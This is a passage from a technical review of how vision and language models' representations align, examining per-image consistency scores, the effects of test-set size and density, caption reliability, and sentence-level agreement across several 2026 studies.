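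A direct check would rank the images by the dispersion of the other three models, then measure how well DINOv2 aligns with language models at each end of that ranking. The paper's left-out test measures only the deviation from the consensus. If the alignment gap between the two ends shrank from a factor of two to, say, 1.2, most of the original gap would come from DINOv2 and only a little from the images.

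These correlations may also have a less interesting explanation. Residuals grow with an image's distance from the centre of the cloud, and some images may lie far from the centre in every model. Suppose that this distance varies by 10% from image to image, in the same way for all the models, and that disagreement about direction varies by 14%, with no relation between the three models in the pool and the fourth. Multiplying distance by directional disagreement then gives a correlation of about 0.34 between dispersion and the left-out model's deviation. This is close to the value for MAE, even though the models do not tend to disagree about direction on the same images. Repeating the test on images at similar distances from the centre would show how much of the correlation remains.

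### Rankings that could come out differently

A better test of robustness would use a criterion that could easily have selected other images. One option is to keep the same four models and replace the residuals with the cosine score from *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*.

Later principal components would also be useful as a contrast to PC1. Their scores are uncorrelated with PC1's by construction, and if PC1 measures overall dispersion, the second component must contrast some models with others. If alignment with language depends on overall dispersion, selecting along the second component should produce a smaller gap or none. An equally large gap would mean that something other than overall dispersion affects alignment. This test only makes sense when the second component explains clearly more variance than the third and fourth. In the case with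 equal correlations of 0.3, all three explain 17.5% of the variance each, and their directions are arbitrary.

Selecting the images with different models would be a stronger test than changing the formula. Researchers could rank the images with four vision models outside the original pool, then measure the original four models' alignment with language. The tested models' residuals would not enter the selection, so a gap of similar size could not come from their own peculiarities. The new models should not just be variants of the original ones, however, since a pool with two more versions of CLIP might repeat any bias in the first.

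A different metric could change the ranking even with the same models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares 44 models, whitens the representations before aligning them, rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance. After whitening, two models can disagree strongly about an image because of a direction that had little effect before. The paper also fits its rotations on one subset of the inputs and scores the rest, while the left-out test by Hosseini and colleagues scores all 1,024 images, leaving none for fitting.

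One could also score each image without rotations, by counting how many of its ten nearest neighbours the vision models have in common. That score does not depend on vector length or on the fit to a consensus, and it is closer to what CKNNA measures between vision and language. An image could score high and also have large residuals. For example, every model might place a coat of arms among other coats of arms, far from the centre.

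## Which inputs models agree on, scored one at a time

The cosine score mentioned earlier as an alternative to dispersion is the main subject of *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, which Shreya Saha, Zoe He and Meenakshi Khosla released in February 2026. They wanted a score for each stimulus that didn't depend on the other stimuli in the test, so they could ask what the images and sentences that models agree on have in common, and whether different groups of models agree on the same ones.

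### Rotate first, score later

Saha and colleagues split their stimuli in two. They use the first part, the fitting set, to align a pool of models to a common average with the Procrustes loop described earlier, and they save each model's rotation. They then apply the saved rotations to the second part, which had no influence on them. If model $p$ represents a new stimulus $j$ by the vector $y_{pj}$ and its saved rotation is $T_p$, the stimulus lands at $y'_{pj} = y_{pj}T_p$ in the shared space. With $N$ models in the pool, the consistency score of the stimulus is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of models:

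$$S_j = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p \neq q} \cos\big(y'_{pj},\, y'_{qj}\big)$$

A score of 1 means every model's vector for the stimulus points in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the directions are unrelated.

For images, the researchers used 45,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for fitting, an average of 45 per category, and scored the other 5,000. To test the shared space, they took an image's position in one model and found the nearest point in another. In a pool of 21 supervised networks, the nearest point was the same image between 64% and 87% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 0.02% by chance. Yet along a typical direction of the shared space, the networks correlated only at about 0.35 to 0.53. The rotations therefore align the models well enough to identify individual images, but much disagreement remains to be measured.

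### The company an image keeps

Saha and colleagues object to the brain studies' swapping search because whether an item counts as high- or low-agreement depends on the rest of the set. Hosseini and colleagues similarly describe their group's earlier work as showing convergence only across groups of stimuli.

Saha and colleagues make the same complaint about an older score that does rate stimuli individually. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, start, as CKA does, from the similarities between stimuli within each model, which rotation leaves unchanged. Let $K_i$ be the list of dot products between stimulus $i$ and every stimulus in the test set in model A, after centring, and $L_i$ the same list in model B. Their score, pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

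$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i = \frac{K_i \cdot L_i}{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}$$

Scoring inputs one at a time can reveal disagreement that an overall score hides. Kolling and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18 from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Such pairs have high overall scores, with CKA above 0.9, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images had a PNKA below 0.85. Images with a higher PNKA also shared more of their nearest neighbours between the two copies.

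Every entry in the two lists refers to another stimulus in the test, so changing the set of stimuli changes the score. In the six-item example from the beginning, the dog's PNKA is 0.99 with all six items but −0.50 without the vehicles, even though neither model's representation of the dog has changed.

The consistency score behaves differently, but it is not free of the problem. Suppose we hold the dog out, learn the alignment from other items, and centre both models on the average of those items:

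| Score for the dog | Tested among all six items | Tested among animals only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PNKA | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Consistency, alignment learned on the other five items | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency, alignment learned on cat and fox | −1 | −1 |

Once the researcher has fixed the alignment, adding or removing test items doesn't change the other items' scores. Changing the fitting set can still turn full agreement (a cosine of 1) into full disagreement (−1), the only two possible values with one unit per model.

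Any score for a single stimulus must use other stimuli as a reference, because a rotation can always make two models' vectors for one stimulus point the same way, hiding any difference in direction. PNKA normally takes its reference stimuli from the test set, while the consistency score takes them from the fitting set. Computing PNKA against a fixed list of reference images would protect it from changes to the test set, just as the fitting set protects the consistency score. The remaining objection would be that PNKA compares only two models at a time, which a researcher can address by averaging over pairs.

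In an appendix, Saha and colleagues tested how much the fitting set matters in practice. They scored bird photographs using rotations learned only from birds, and again using rotations learned from all categories. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, and the same was true for animals as a whole. So narrowing the fitting set to one category does much less harm with real networks than in the dog example. But when they learned the rotations from everything except birds, the birds' scores were largely uncorrelated with their usual ones.

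A likely reason is that a rotation can only reliably align directions along which the fitting images vary. Imagine two models that each have one direction for general content and a second for details found only in birds. If the fitting set has no birds, every image in it sits at zero along the second direction, so the fit cannot determine that direction's orientation and may leave it reversed in one model. If it does, a bird at (1, 1) in the first model is at (1, −1) in the second, and its cosine is 0. A plainer bird, at (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), scores 0.92. The models arrange both birds identically, and both would have scored 1 if the fitting set had included birds. The first bird scores lower only because it has more bird-specific detail.

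Saha and colleagues call their score "independent of the surrounding stimulus set". This is true of the test set, but it is true of the set used to fit the rotations only if that set contains the same kind of stimuli as those being scored. They conclude in an appendix that the method does not generalise reliably to other kinds. The ImageNet scores are fairly safe from this problem because the scored images come from the same categories as the images used to fit the rotations.

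### Different pools, similar rankings

Saha and colleagues compared pools of convolutional networks with pools of transformers, supervised with self-supervised networks, and large networks with small ones, and the images' scores were highly correlated in every comparison. This suggests that a low score doesn't only reflect a peculiarity of the models in one pool. Some of the other pools share models, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but the convolutional and transformer pools have none in common.

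Averaging over models helps produce these high correlations. The left-out test of the dispersion ranking implied that two single models' deviations on the same image correlate at only about 0.21. If that figure applied here, the averages of two separate pools of five models would correlate at 0.57, and those of two pools of twenty at 0.84. Two pools can therefore produce nearly the same ranking even when individual networks differ considerably from it. The ranking is a sound guide to how much vision networks in general disagree on an image, but it poorly predicts how much any one network will deviate.

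Scores from pools of untrained, randomly initialized networks were largely uncorrelated with scores from trained ones. This rules out explanations in which an image's raw pixels or the networks' design determine its score before any training. Simple visual properties could still influence the scores, since blur, for example, might affect trained networks but not untrained ones.

The result was similar but weaker for language models. Correlations between pools with substantially different designs were moderate, and trained and untrained pools had a weak positive correlation. Saha and colleagues suggest that some of this structure comes from initialisation or from tokenisation, which splits text into word pieces for the model. A trained model and its untrained copy can share a tokeniser, so a sentence that breaks into unusual pieces may be unusual for both.

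### What high-scoring images have in common

Saha and colleagues looked through the ImageNet photographs at each end of the ranking and found that high-scoring ones tend to be unambiguous examples of their category, while low-scoring ones are often ambiguous, cluttered or atypical. They then measured each image's prototypicality, which is how close it lies to the average of its category in the models' representations, and found that it correlated strongly with consistency.

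Part of this correlation probably comes from what models share in general, with no special agreement about typical images. Mehrer and colleagues found that copies of a network agree much more about the arrangement of categories than about the images within them. Suppose every model puts a category in the same place, at distance 1 from the centre, and an image differs from its category average by a vector of length $d$, of which the models share only 20% (measured by squared length). The expected cosine is then roughly

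$$\frac{1 + 0.2\,d^2}{1 + d^2}$$

A typical image with $d = 0.5$ scores 0.84, and an atypical one with $d = 1.5$ scores 0.45. The models share the same proportion of the detail in both cases, so the typical image scores higher only because it has less detail to disagree about. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* gives some support for this explanation. It split models' representations into dimensions and found that the dimensions recurring across many models captured high-level, conceptual properties of objects.

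Classifiers also represent an image more consistently when more of them give it the same label, right or wrong. Saha and colleagues use this count as a version of dichotomous data difficulty, the measure that Meding and colleagues used to sort images into trivial and impossible. Meding and colleagues counted only correct labels, but in Saha and colleagues' version, a photograph that every network mislabels in the same way counts as easy.

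This is partly expected, because the scores come from supervised classifiers. A classifier computes its label from its internal representation, so networks that put an image in the same place relative to the categories will usually give it the same label. But the link also appears without a shared space. In the experiment with two copies of ResNet-18, Kolling and colleagues found that the copies labelled most of the low-PNKA images differently, and that most of those were misclassified. Training on categories also cannot be the whole explanation, because self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, rank images much as supervised ones do.

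### Ratings by people

So far, "easy" has meant easy for networks. Saha and colleagues also tested whether consistency is related to people's experience of images, using THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 object photographs with ratings by people. They compared consistency with memorability (how likely people are to remember an image after a brief look), nameability (how far people agree on a name for the object) and recognisability (how easily people can identify the object). None had a significant relationship with consistency.

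This fits an earlier result, that people's answers followed classifiers' difficulty ranking only weakly. It is harder to reconcile with the researchers' own impression that low-scoring ImageNet photographs are ambiguous "even for human observers", since an object that is hard to make out should be harder to name. This may be because THINGS contains high-quality, curated pictures of objects. If people can name nearly all of them, nameability varies too little to correlate strongly with anything.

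The rotations may also explain the null result. They were learned on ImageNet, while THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of object, and some of those may differ from the ImageNet photographs about as much as the birds in the appendix did from the images used there. Noise from badly fitted directions would weaken any real link with the ratings. Saha and colleagues argue that the method transfers well because the correlations between pools on ImageNet and those on THINGS correlate at about 0.99. But that figure compares whole pools, so it could stay high even if some images were scored badly. All the pools learned their rotations from the same photographs, and an object missing from ImageNet could get a poor score in every pool for the same reason. Learning new rotations on half of THINGS and scoring the other half would show whether the null result holds.

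People's judgments about meaning do follow the alignment. Saha and colleagues mapped the representations of two vision models and two language models, none trained on image-caption pairs, into one shared space and measured the cosine similarity between photographs and candidate captions. These similarities had a rank correlation of 0.54 with experts' ratings of how well the captions fitted, almost as high as the 0.57 for CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs. This is compatible with the null result, which concerned how well people remember a photograph rather than how well a caption fits it.

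### Sentences

For language, Saha and colleagues used 1,500 six-word sentences from an earlier brain study. Of these, 1,000 were chosen for variety and 500 because a model predicted that they would produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. Language models agreed most on sentences about everyday actions and places, such as walking into a living room or sitting in a chair. They agreed least on biomedical statements, fragments and scraps of web advertising.

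The researchers then calculated partial correlations, which measure the link between consistency and one property after removing whatever the other measured properties can predict. These are averages over four pools of language models:

| Property of the sentence | Partial correlation with consistency |
| --- | --- |
| Log-probability (how predictable GPT2-XL finds it) | 0.19 |
| Mental states (evokes thoughts or intentions) | 0.15 |
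| Imageability (easy to picture) | 0.14 |
| Places | 0.09 |
| Frequency | about 0.04 |
| Positive or negative emotion | about 0 |
| Arousal | −0.09 |
| Plausibility | −0.13 |

Predictability has the strongest link to consistency, but at 0.19 the link is still weak. Among sentences that are alike in the other properties, predictability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in consistency (the square of 0.19). The listed properties don't explain most of what makes language models disagree about a sentence.

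Plausible sentences tend to be predictable, so the negative value for plausibility doesn't show that models disagree about sentences that make sense. Suppose plausibility and predictability correlate at 0.7 and nothing else matters. If consistency had a plain correlation of about 0.14 with predictability and none with plausibility, the partial correlations would be 0.19 for predictability and −0.13 for plausibility. The negative value would then mean only that, of two equally predictable sentences, the more plausible one tends to score slightly lower.

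### Two studies that disagree about clutter

In their 2024 preprint, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues also collected human ratings of the stimuli they had selected by swapping. Raters judged the high-agreement sentences more frequent and more general in meaning than the low-agreement ones, and the high-agreement images more cluttered and less pleasing. Next-word prediction did not differ between the sets of sentences.

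The two studies agree more about sentences than they appear to. The technical and biomedical statements that divide the models in Saha's data are far from general in meaning. Frequency also correlates with consistency in that data until the researchers control for predictability, and the preprint's comparisons of ratings don't include such a control.

The remaining disagreement is over predictability, which has the strongest link with agreement in one study and none in the other. The preprint's sets may be too small to show the link. If log-probability correlates with consistency at 0.19 and the high and low sets differ by two standard deviations in consistency, they should differ by 0.38 standard deviations in log-probability. With 80 sentences in each set, a significance test would miss a difference of that size about one time in three. The materials could also explain the conflicting results.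 The preprint's selected sentences were not linguistic outliers, whereas the six-word collection includes junk text from the web that is both unpredictable and hard to represent. A few dozen such items could produce much of a correlation of 0.19, and recomputing the correlation without them would be a simple check.

The two findings about clutter have opposite signs, so they do conflict. The preprint's finding is better supported because it is based on ratings, while Saha and colleagues noticed the clutter when looking through images at the extremes and did not measure it.

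The choice of photographs could explain the reversal. An ImageNet photograph has one official label, but a cluttered photograph often contains several objects that could be the labeled one. A network trained on those labels may respond mainly to the dog, the sofa or the lamp, so different networks can easily represent the same photograph differently. The preprint's images come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that usually contain several objects. A cluttered COCO photograph may be obviously a kitchen or a street, because many of its details indicate the same scene.

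The swapping search could also select cluttered images because it scores whole sets rather than single images. Cluttered kitchens and cluttered streets contrast strongly with each other, so the search would keep both. The set would then be cluttered on average, even if models represent each of its images no more consistently than any other image.

A difference in models is a less likely cause. Saha and colleagues found nearly the same ranking across model pools with very different designs, so the models could explain a reversal only if the preprint's seven vision models were unlike all of those pools.

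To compare networks with brains, Saha and colleagues also scored COCO photographs from the set of 1,000 that the preprint used. Correlating the networks' scores with clutter ratings for the same photographs would take little work and would separate the two main explanations. A positive correlation would point to the type of photograph as the explanation, and a negative one would point to the search for whole sets.

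So far, "easy" and "high-agreement" mean nearly the same thing only for classifiers looking at photographs from the categories they learned, and only if an easy photograph is one that the classifiers give the same label. If an easy photograph is instead one they label correctly, Meding's impossible images can be exceptions, because networks can agree firmly on a wrong answer. For language models, predictable sentences are only slightly more likely to have high agreement. There is no demonstrated connection between how easily people name or recognise objects and how similarly models represent them. A researcher who replaces a random test set with a high-agreement one is therefore not just making the test easier, and cannot assume that people would notice any difference in difficulty.

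### Do brains and models agree about the same images?

The two groups also reached different conclusions about the brain. Saha and colleagues applied their method to fMRI recordings from four people who all saw the same 1,000 photographs, treating each person's version of a brain region as a separate model. The alignment partly worked. In one part of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, a held-out photograph's closest match in another person's recordings was the same photograph 24% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

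Image rankings were similar among early visual regions and among higher regions, but much less similar between the two groups. Both groups' rankings were only weakly related to the ranking from artificial networks such as ResNets. This evidence suggests that the photographs different people's brains represent alike are not particularly the ones different networks represent alike. However, in the preprint by Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, selecting images for agreement between brains raised agreement between vision models.

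Both results could be right if the link is weak, because selecting extreme images and averaging over them can reveal a tendency that is hard to detect image by image. A chance level of 1% implies about 100 held-out photographs, and in a sample of that size a true correlation of 0.15 would be only one and a half standard errors from zero. The 80 photographs with the highest brain consistency out of 1,000 would lie about 1.9 standard deviations above average in brain consistency. With the same correlation of 0.15, they would lie about 0.28 standard deviations above average in model consistency, which is two and a half standard errors for a set of 80.

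Noise makes the first design even less sensitive. With only four people, one person's lapse of attention lowers an image's score, and the networks have no equivalent lapse. The strong correlations between neighbouring brain regions don't show that the scores are reliable, because the same four people contributed to every region and one lapse could affect every region's scores. Dividing the people into two pairs and correlating the pairs' scores would give a fairer estimate of reliability. If the pairs barely agreed, noise alone could explain their lack of agreement with ResNets.

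The preprint's result has a different weakness, which is that strong contrasts within a selected set could have raised agreement even if brains and models don't both represent any single photograph consistently. The consistency score on single images is much less vulnerable to this problem. The two studies may therefore have found different things, the preprint a shared sensitivity to broad contrasts and the other study little shared ranking of individual photographs.

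Weak agreement about individual photographs would not contradict Chen and Bonner's evidence that brains and models share dimensions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* also supports this, finding that among 162 models, those with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.74. Both results describe what systems represent over a whole collection, so a person's brain and a network can both have a dimension for "animal" even if people differ most over one photograph of a dog and networks over another.

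Saha and colleagues conclude more narrowly that images that expose differences between architectures need not expose differences between people. The networks in their pools differ in design, depth or training method, and people do not differ in those ways. They propose looking for populations of networks that differ more as individual brains do. Mehrer's ten copies of one classifier, which differ only in their random starting weights, would be a natural first candidate. If the images that divide these copies were also the ones that divide people, the weak correlation with ResNets would be a result of using networks that differ in the wrong ways.

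## How the size, density and content of the test set change the score

In the studies described so far, researchers chose inputs to raise or lower agreement. A test set can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The same two models can score differently depending on how many images the set contains, how similar the images are, how many captions each image has, or what kinds of sentence the set includes.

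### More images, closer neighbours

Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, changing only the collection in which they searched for each pair's neighbours. They expanded it from those 1,024 pairs to a million Wikipedia pairs, and then used 15 million images and captions from the web. Between the smallest and largest collections, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the single-neighbour score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

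In a collection of a thousand items, an item's nearest neighbour is often not very similar to it. In OpenLLaMA's representations, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.50 among the 1,024 pairs and 0.76 among a million. Two models can therefore share a neighbour in the smaller collection only because neither has a closer match.

Suppose two models sort items into the same 100 equal categories but arrange the items within each category independently:

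| Items in the collection | Items per category | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1% of the collection as neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The models are the same in every row. With ten neighbours, the score mostly measures whether they share categories when the collection is small, but it measures whether they share the arrangement inside a category when the collection is large. Koepke and colleagues found the same contrast in real models, where the score stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at one per hundred items. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but not fine structure.

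The real scores, however, fall more slowly than those in the table. The score of 0.135 on 1,024 pairs is about 14 times chance, and the score of 0.008 on 15 million is about 12,000 times chance. Models that shared only 100 categories would level off at about 100 times chance, so these two seem to share some much finer distinctions. But the matches in the largest collections are mostly near-duplicates that Koepke's group failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently, which weakens this evidence. The group also argues that multiples of chance are the wrong measure of convergence, since two identical representations would share all their neighbours at every collection size.

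Agreement does not always fall as the collection grows. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA shared their single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of items at every collection size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45%. DINOv2 and CLIP's image model, which have less in common, agreed less often, but their score also fell far less than the score between vision and language models. The vision-language score still dropped when the researchers chose the best layers again at each size, tried other models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words.

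Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured the effect of size more cleanly in October. They used nested collections of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, so the source of the images stayed the same. The median ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The rate of decline depended strongly on the kind of pair:

| Pair of models | Change in score each time the collection doubles |
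| --- | --- |
| Vision and language | −33% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| Two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, from different random starts | −1% |
| Unrelated representations | −50% |

Studies that discard images can raise their scores just by making the test set smaller. At the rate for vision and language, removing a quarter of the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs would raise a neighbour score by about 18% from the change in size alone, which is twice the earlier estimate from Koepke's figures.

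Crowding can also raise a score. In another test by Koepke's group, on ImageNet photographs, pairs of vision models shared 48% to 68% of their ten nearest neighbours when the collection had one image per category, and 73% to 82% when it had twenty. With twenty, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph will usually all come from the 19 other photographs of the same kind of dog. Two random selections of ten from those 19 would share 53% on average. The score therefore depends on the number of items per category as well as the total size of the collection.

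### Chance agreement and the meaning of "local"

In February 2026, before Koepke's paper appeared, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about shared neighbours. They were concerned with how much agreement arises by chance. To measure it, they shuffle the pairing so that each image goes with an unrelated caption, compute the score again, and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is the level that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

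$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A score no higher than $\tau$ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

The chance level of the neighbour score depends only on the numbers of neighbours and stimuli, so it is the same for every model. The chance level of CKA grows roughly with the number of dimensions the representations spread over, divided by the number of stimuli. Two unrelated representations that spread evenly over 50 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.05 on 1,024 stimuli, but nearly 0.4 on 80. A small test set therefore raises CKA most for models whose representations spread over many dimensions, and these tend to be the larger models.

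Researchers usually search all pairs of layers for the highest score, which adds to the problem because deeper models have more pairs to search. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions, repeated the whole search, and used the results to calibrate the maximum. They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 Wikipedia items. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout.

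Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so they test coarse structure. With ten neighbours out of a million Wikipedia pairs, better language models no longer align clearly better with vision models. The trend returns when the neighbourhood grows to 1% of the pairs. On this reading, the agreement that Gröger's group calls local is the same broad agreement that other scores capture, and it is called local because the test set is small.

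Shi and colleagues dispute the other half of the Aristotelian claim, that the overall layout doesn't converge. They object that the layer with the highest score and the layer with the highest chance level can be different. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 and its highest chance level, at another layer, is 0.10, while the figures for a larger model are 0.36 and 0.25. Calibrating the highest score against the highest chance level gives about 0.22 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one, which reverses their order. If chance at both best layers were only 0.05, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.26 and 0.33.

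In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum CKA across layer pairs turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. At a layer chosen in advance, with the original study's preprocessing, the trend kept its sign in all four families that Shi's group tested. This is good evidence that the calibration step can create the reversal, but not that the overall layout converges, because the LLaMA-1 comparison has only three sizes and a different way of normalising the activations reversed the trend at a fixed layer in another family. Contrary to one of the group's predictions, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend. A larger test set would avoid much of this dispute, because CKA's chance level falls as stimuli are added.

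Shi and colleagues explain the conflict between these papers with the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. They order tests of alignment by strength, where one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. The strongest test is exact agreement on all distances. It guarantees agreement on the order of the distances, which in turn guarantees agreement on every item's nearest neighbours. The tests form a lattice instead of a single ranking because some, such as tests with different numbers of neighbours, don't imply each other. In the six-item example at the start, the two models agreed on every item's two nearest neighbours but on the single nearest neighbour for only a third of the items.

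The Platonic hypothesis, in its idealised form, is a claim about agreement at the top of this order, but its main evidence comes from comparing neighbours, which is near the bottom. Enlarging the test set while still comparing ten neighbours also makes the comparison finer, because the tenth neighbour gets closer. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse that Koepke's group found at least partly to a change of scale. Both groups find that vision and language models share fewer neighbours at finer scales, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much fine-scale agreement the word "convergence" requires.

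### One caption is a small sample

The comparisons between vision and language above mostly give the language model one caption per image. A caption leaves out most of the picture, and another writer would have mentioned different things. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) works out how much this lowers measured alignment.

In his model, a language model's representation of a caption has two parts. One is the average over all the captions that people might write for the scene, and the other is the deviation caused by this particular caption. If deviations are unrelated from one caption to the next and unrelated to the image side, linear CKA splits into three factors:

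$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{CKA}^{*} \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}$$

$\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the alignment between the two models' average representations of the scenes. Each $A$ is a reliability factor between 0 and 1. If $B$ is the covariance of the scene averages and $W$ the covariance of the deviations, then

$$A = \frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B + W\|_F}$$

With one dimension, this is the share of variance due to differences between scenes. The image factor is 1 when every vision model receives the same image file.

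Suppose the true alignment between two models is 0.40 on each of two sets of images. If the captions have a reliability of 0.8 on the first set and 0.4 on the second, the observed CKA is 0.32 on the first and 0.16 on the second. The second score is half the first because the captions are less reliable, even though the models share the same amount of structure on both sets.

Reliabilities do differ this much, at least between language models. Kutlu compared DINOv2 with 16 language models on 3,200 COCO images, each with five captions by different people, and found text reliabilities from 0.23 to 0.80. On 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each, they ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. These differences can change which model scores highest. On the clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a CKA of 0.27 with DINOv2, while a Pythia model about 300 times larger had 0.17. Correcting for reliability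 raised these scores to 0.52 and 0.55, which reversed the order. The sentence encoder had scored higher before correction because it represented different captions of the same clip more consistently.

Kutlu tested the method by estimating reliability from two captions per clip and predicting the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 other captions. The average error was at most 0.004. A similar test on COCO was less precise because it used different images for the prediction and the measurement, and its uncertainty was slightly too large to meet the standard he had set in advance. The correction estimates alignment with the average human caption, so if every writer ignores the background, adding more captions will not recover it.

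Averaging captions also raises the neighbour score, though no equally simple formula exists for it. For the same Pythia model, overlap with DINOv2 on COCO rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with the average of five. Koepke's group had found that adding extra captions as separate items lowered the score, because the captions of one image can then displace one another from the neighbour list.

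Kutlu's results also weaken one of Koepke's controls. The two OpenLLaMA models in that control received identical captions, so their agreement could reflect a caption's wording as well as the scene it describes. Across 120 pairs of language models on COCO, Kutlu found a median CKA of 0.57 when both models received the same caption and 0.19 when they received different captions of the same image. Koepke's control still shows that neighbour scores don't necessarily collapse in large collections. But for a fair comparison with vision-language agreement, the two language models would need different captions of the same image, and neither group reports that test for neighbour scores.

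### Could captions explain the doubling?

Hosseini and colleagues found up to twice as much alignment between vision and language models on low-dispersion images, but they did not filter the captions. One untested explanation is that captions of low-dispersion images are more reliable, which could produce a doubling even if the models share the same amount of structure on both sets of images.

This is plausible for two reasons. An image that vision models represent differently may show a cluttered or unusual scene, which two people may describe differently. The Wikipedia captions are also poor descriptions. Koepke and colleagues found that language models from different families represented the original captions less similarly (an RSA of 0.75) than machine-written ones (0.92 to 0.99).

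Captions could be equally good on both sets and still differ in reliability, because reliability also depends on how varied the scenes are. If deviations between captions have a quarter of the variance of the differences between scenes, reliability in one dimension is 0.8. If another set has equally good captions but one sixth of the variance between scenes, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.5 and reliability falls to 0.4. A hundred photographs of harbours would have this problem, since differences in wording could separate the captions more than differences between the harbours do.

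However, unreliable captions seem unlikely to explain the whole doubling. The same language model would need to be about twice as reliable on one group of images as on the other, whereas the wide range in Kutlu's data is between language models on the same images. In addition, Kutlu's formula applies to linear CKA, while Hosseini's group used CKNNA, so the effect of unreliable captions on the published result could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

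An experiment with several captions per image would decide the matter. If unreliable captions cause the gap, it should shrink as the researchers average more of them. If the models really share less structure on high-dispersion images, it should stay. With the numbers used above, and deviations that vary in the same directions as the scenes do, the two explanations predict:

| | True alignment | Caption reliability | CKA with one caption | CKA with the average of five |
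| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-dispersion images | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| High-dispersion images, if captions are the cause | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| High-dispersion images, if shared structure is the cause | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The two explanations for the high-dispersion images predict the same score with one caption. With five captions, one explanation predicts that the gap shrinks from a factor of two to a factor of 1.2, and the other predicts that it stays at two. Kutlu proved that averaging helps even more when the deviations vary in different directions from the scenes, so the two predictions would then differ more.

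The test needs no new data because COCO already has five captions for each image. One would rank the images by dispersion with the same four vision models, estimate reliability separately for low- and high-dispersion images, and compare the alignments after correcting for reliability. Repeating the comparison with CKNNA on averaged captions would make the scoring match the original. The result might not carry over fully to Wikipedia, where a caption often gives a name or date instead of describing the picture. Settling the original finding would take several new, independently written captions for each of the 1,024 images. A quicker check could use the machine-written captions Koepke's group has already made for them. If the doubling shrank with those captions, poor original captions would be the likely reason. If it remained, differences between captions could still be the cause.

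### Sentences that share a meaning or a form

For sentences, the content of the test set can be controlled directly. Wu and Khosla used this in October 2026 to find out which differences between sentences 16 language models agree about. They started from 150 varied sentences, called anchors, and built groups of 50 sentences around each one. The members of a group had one property in common and differed in others. Wu and Khosla computed RSA among the anchors, then inside each group:

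| Test set | What its sentences share | Average RSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchors | nothing in particular | 0.48 |
| Task | the task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Semantic | the meaning | 0.50 |
| Discourse | the surrounding context | 0.46 |
| Entity | the relations described, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Syntactic | the grammatical form | 0.33 |

Agreement dropped clearly only in the syntactic groups, where the sentences share a grammatical form but differ in wording and meaning. In the semantic groups, where the sentences are paraphrases that differ in wording and grammar, the models agreed as much as they did on varied sentences. Some of the 0.48 agreement on varied sentences therefore probably comes from differences in grammar. The score from a test set written to a template, as many controlled language tests are, would not include that part.

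Agreement drops less within these groups than among the pairs that the models themselves place close together, where it was near 0.10, compared with about 0.53 overall. Part of that larger drop may come from how Wu and Khosla selected the pairs. In one version, they kept a pair if it was close in either model. Such a pair is often less close in the other model, which lowers the correlation. If the distances in two models followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.53, keeping the pairs among the closest 0.5% in either model would give a correlation of roughly −0.25. Selecting pairs this way does not always lower the local score, but it can do so even when agreement is equally imperfect at every distance, so the drop does not directly measure how much worse the models agree on close pairs.

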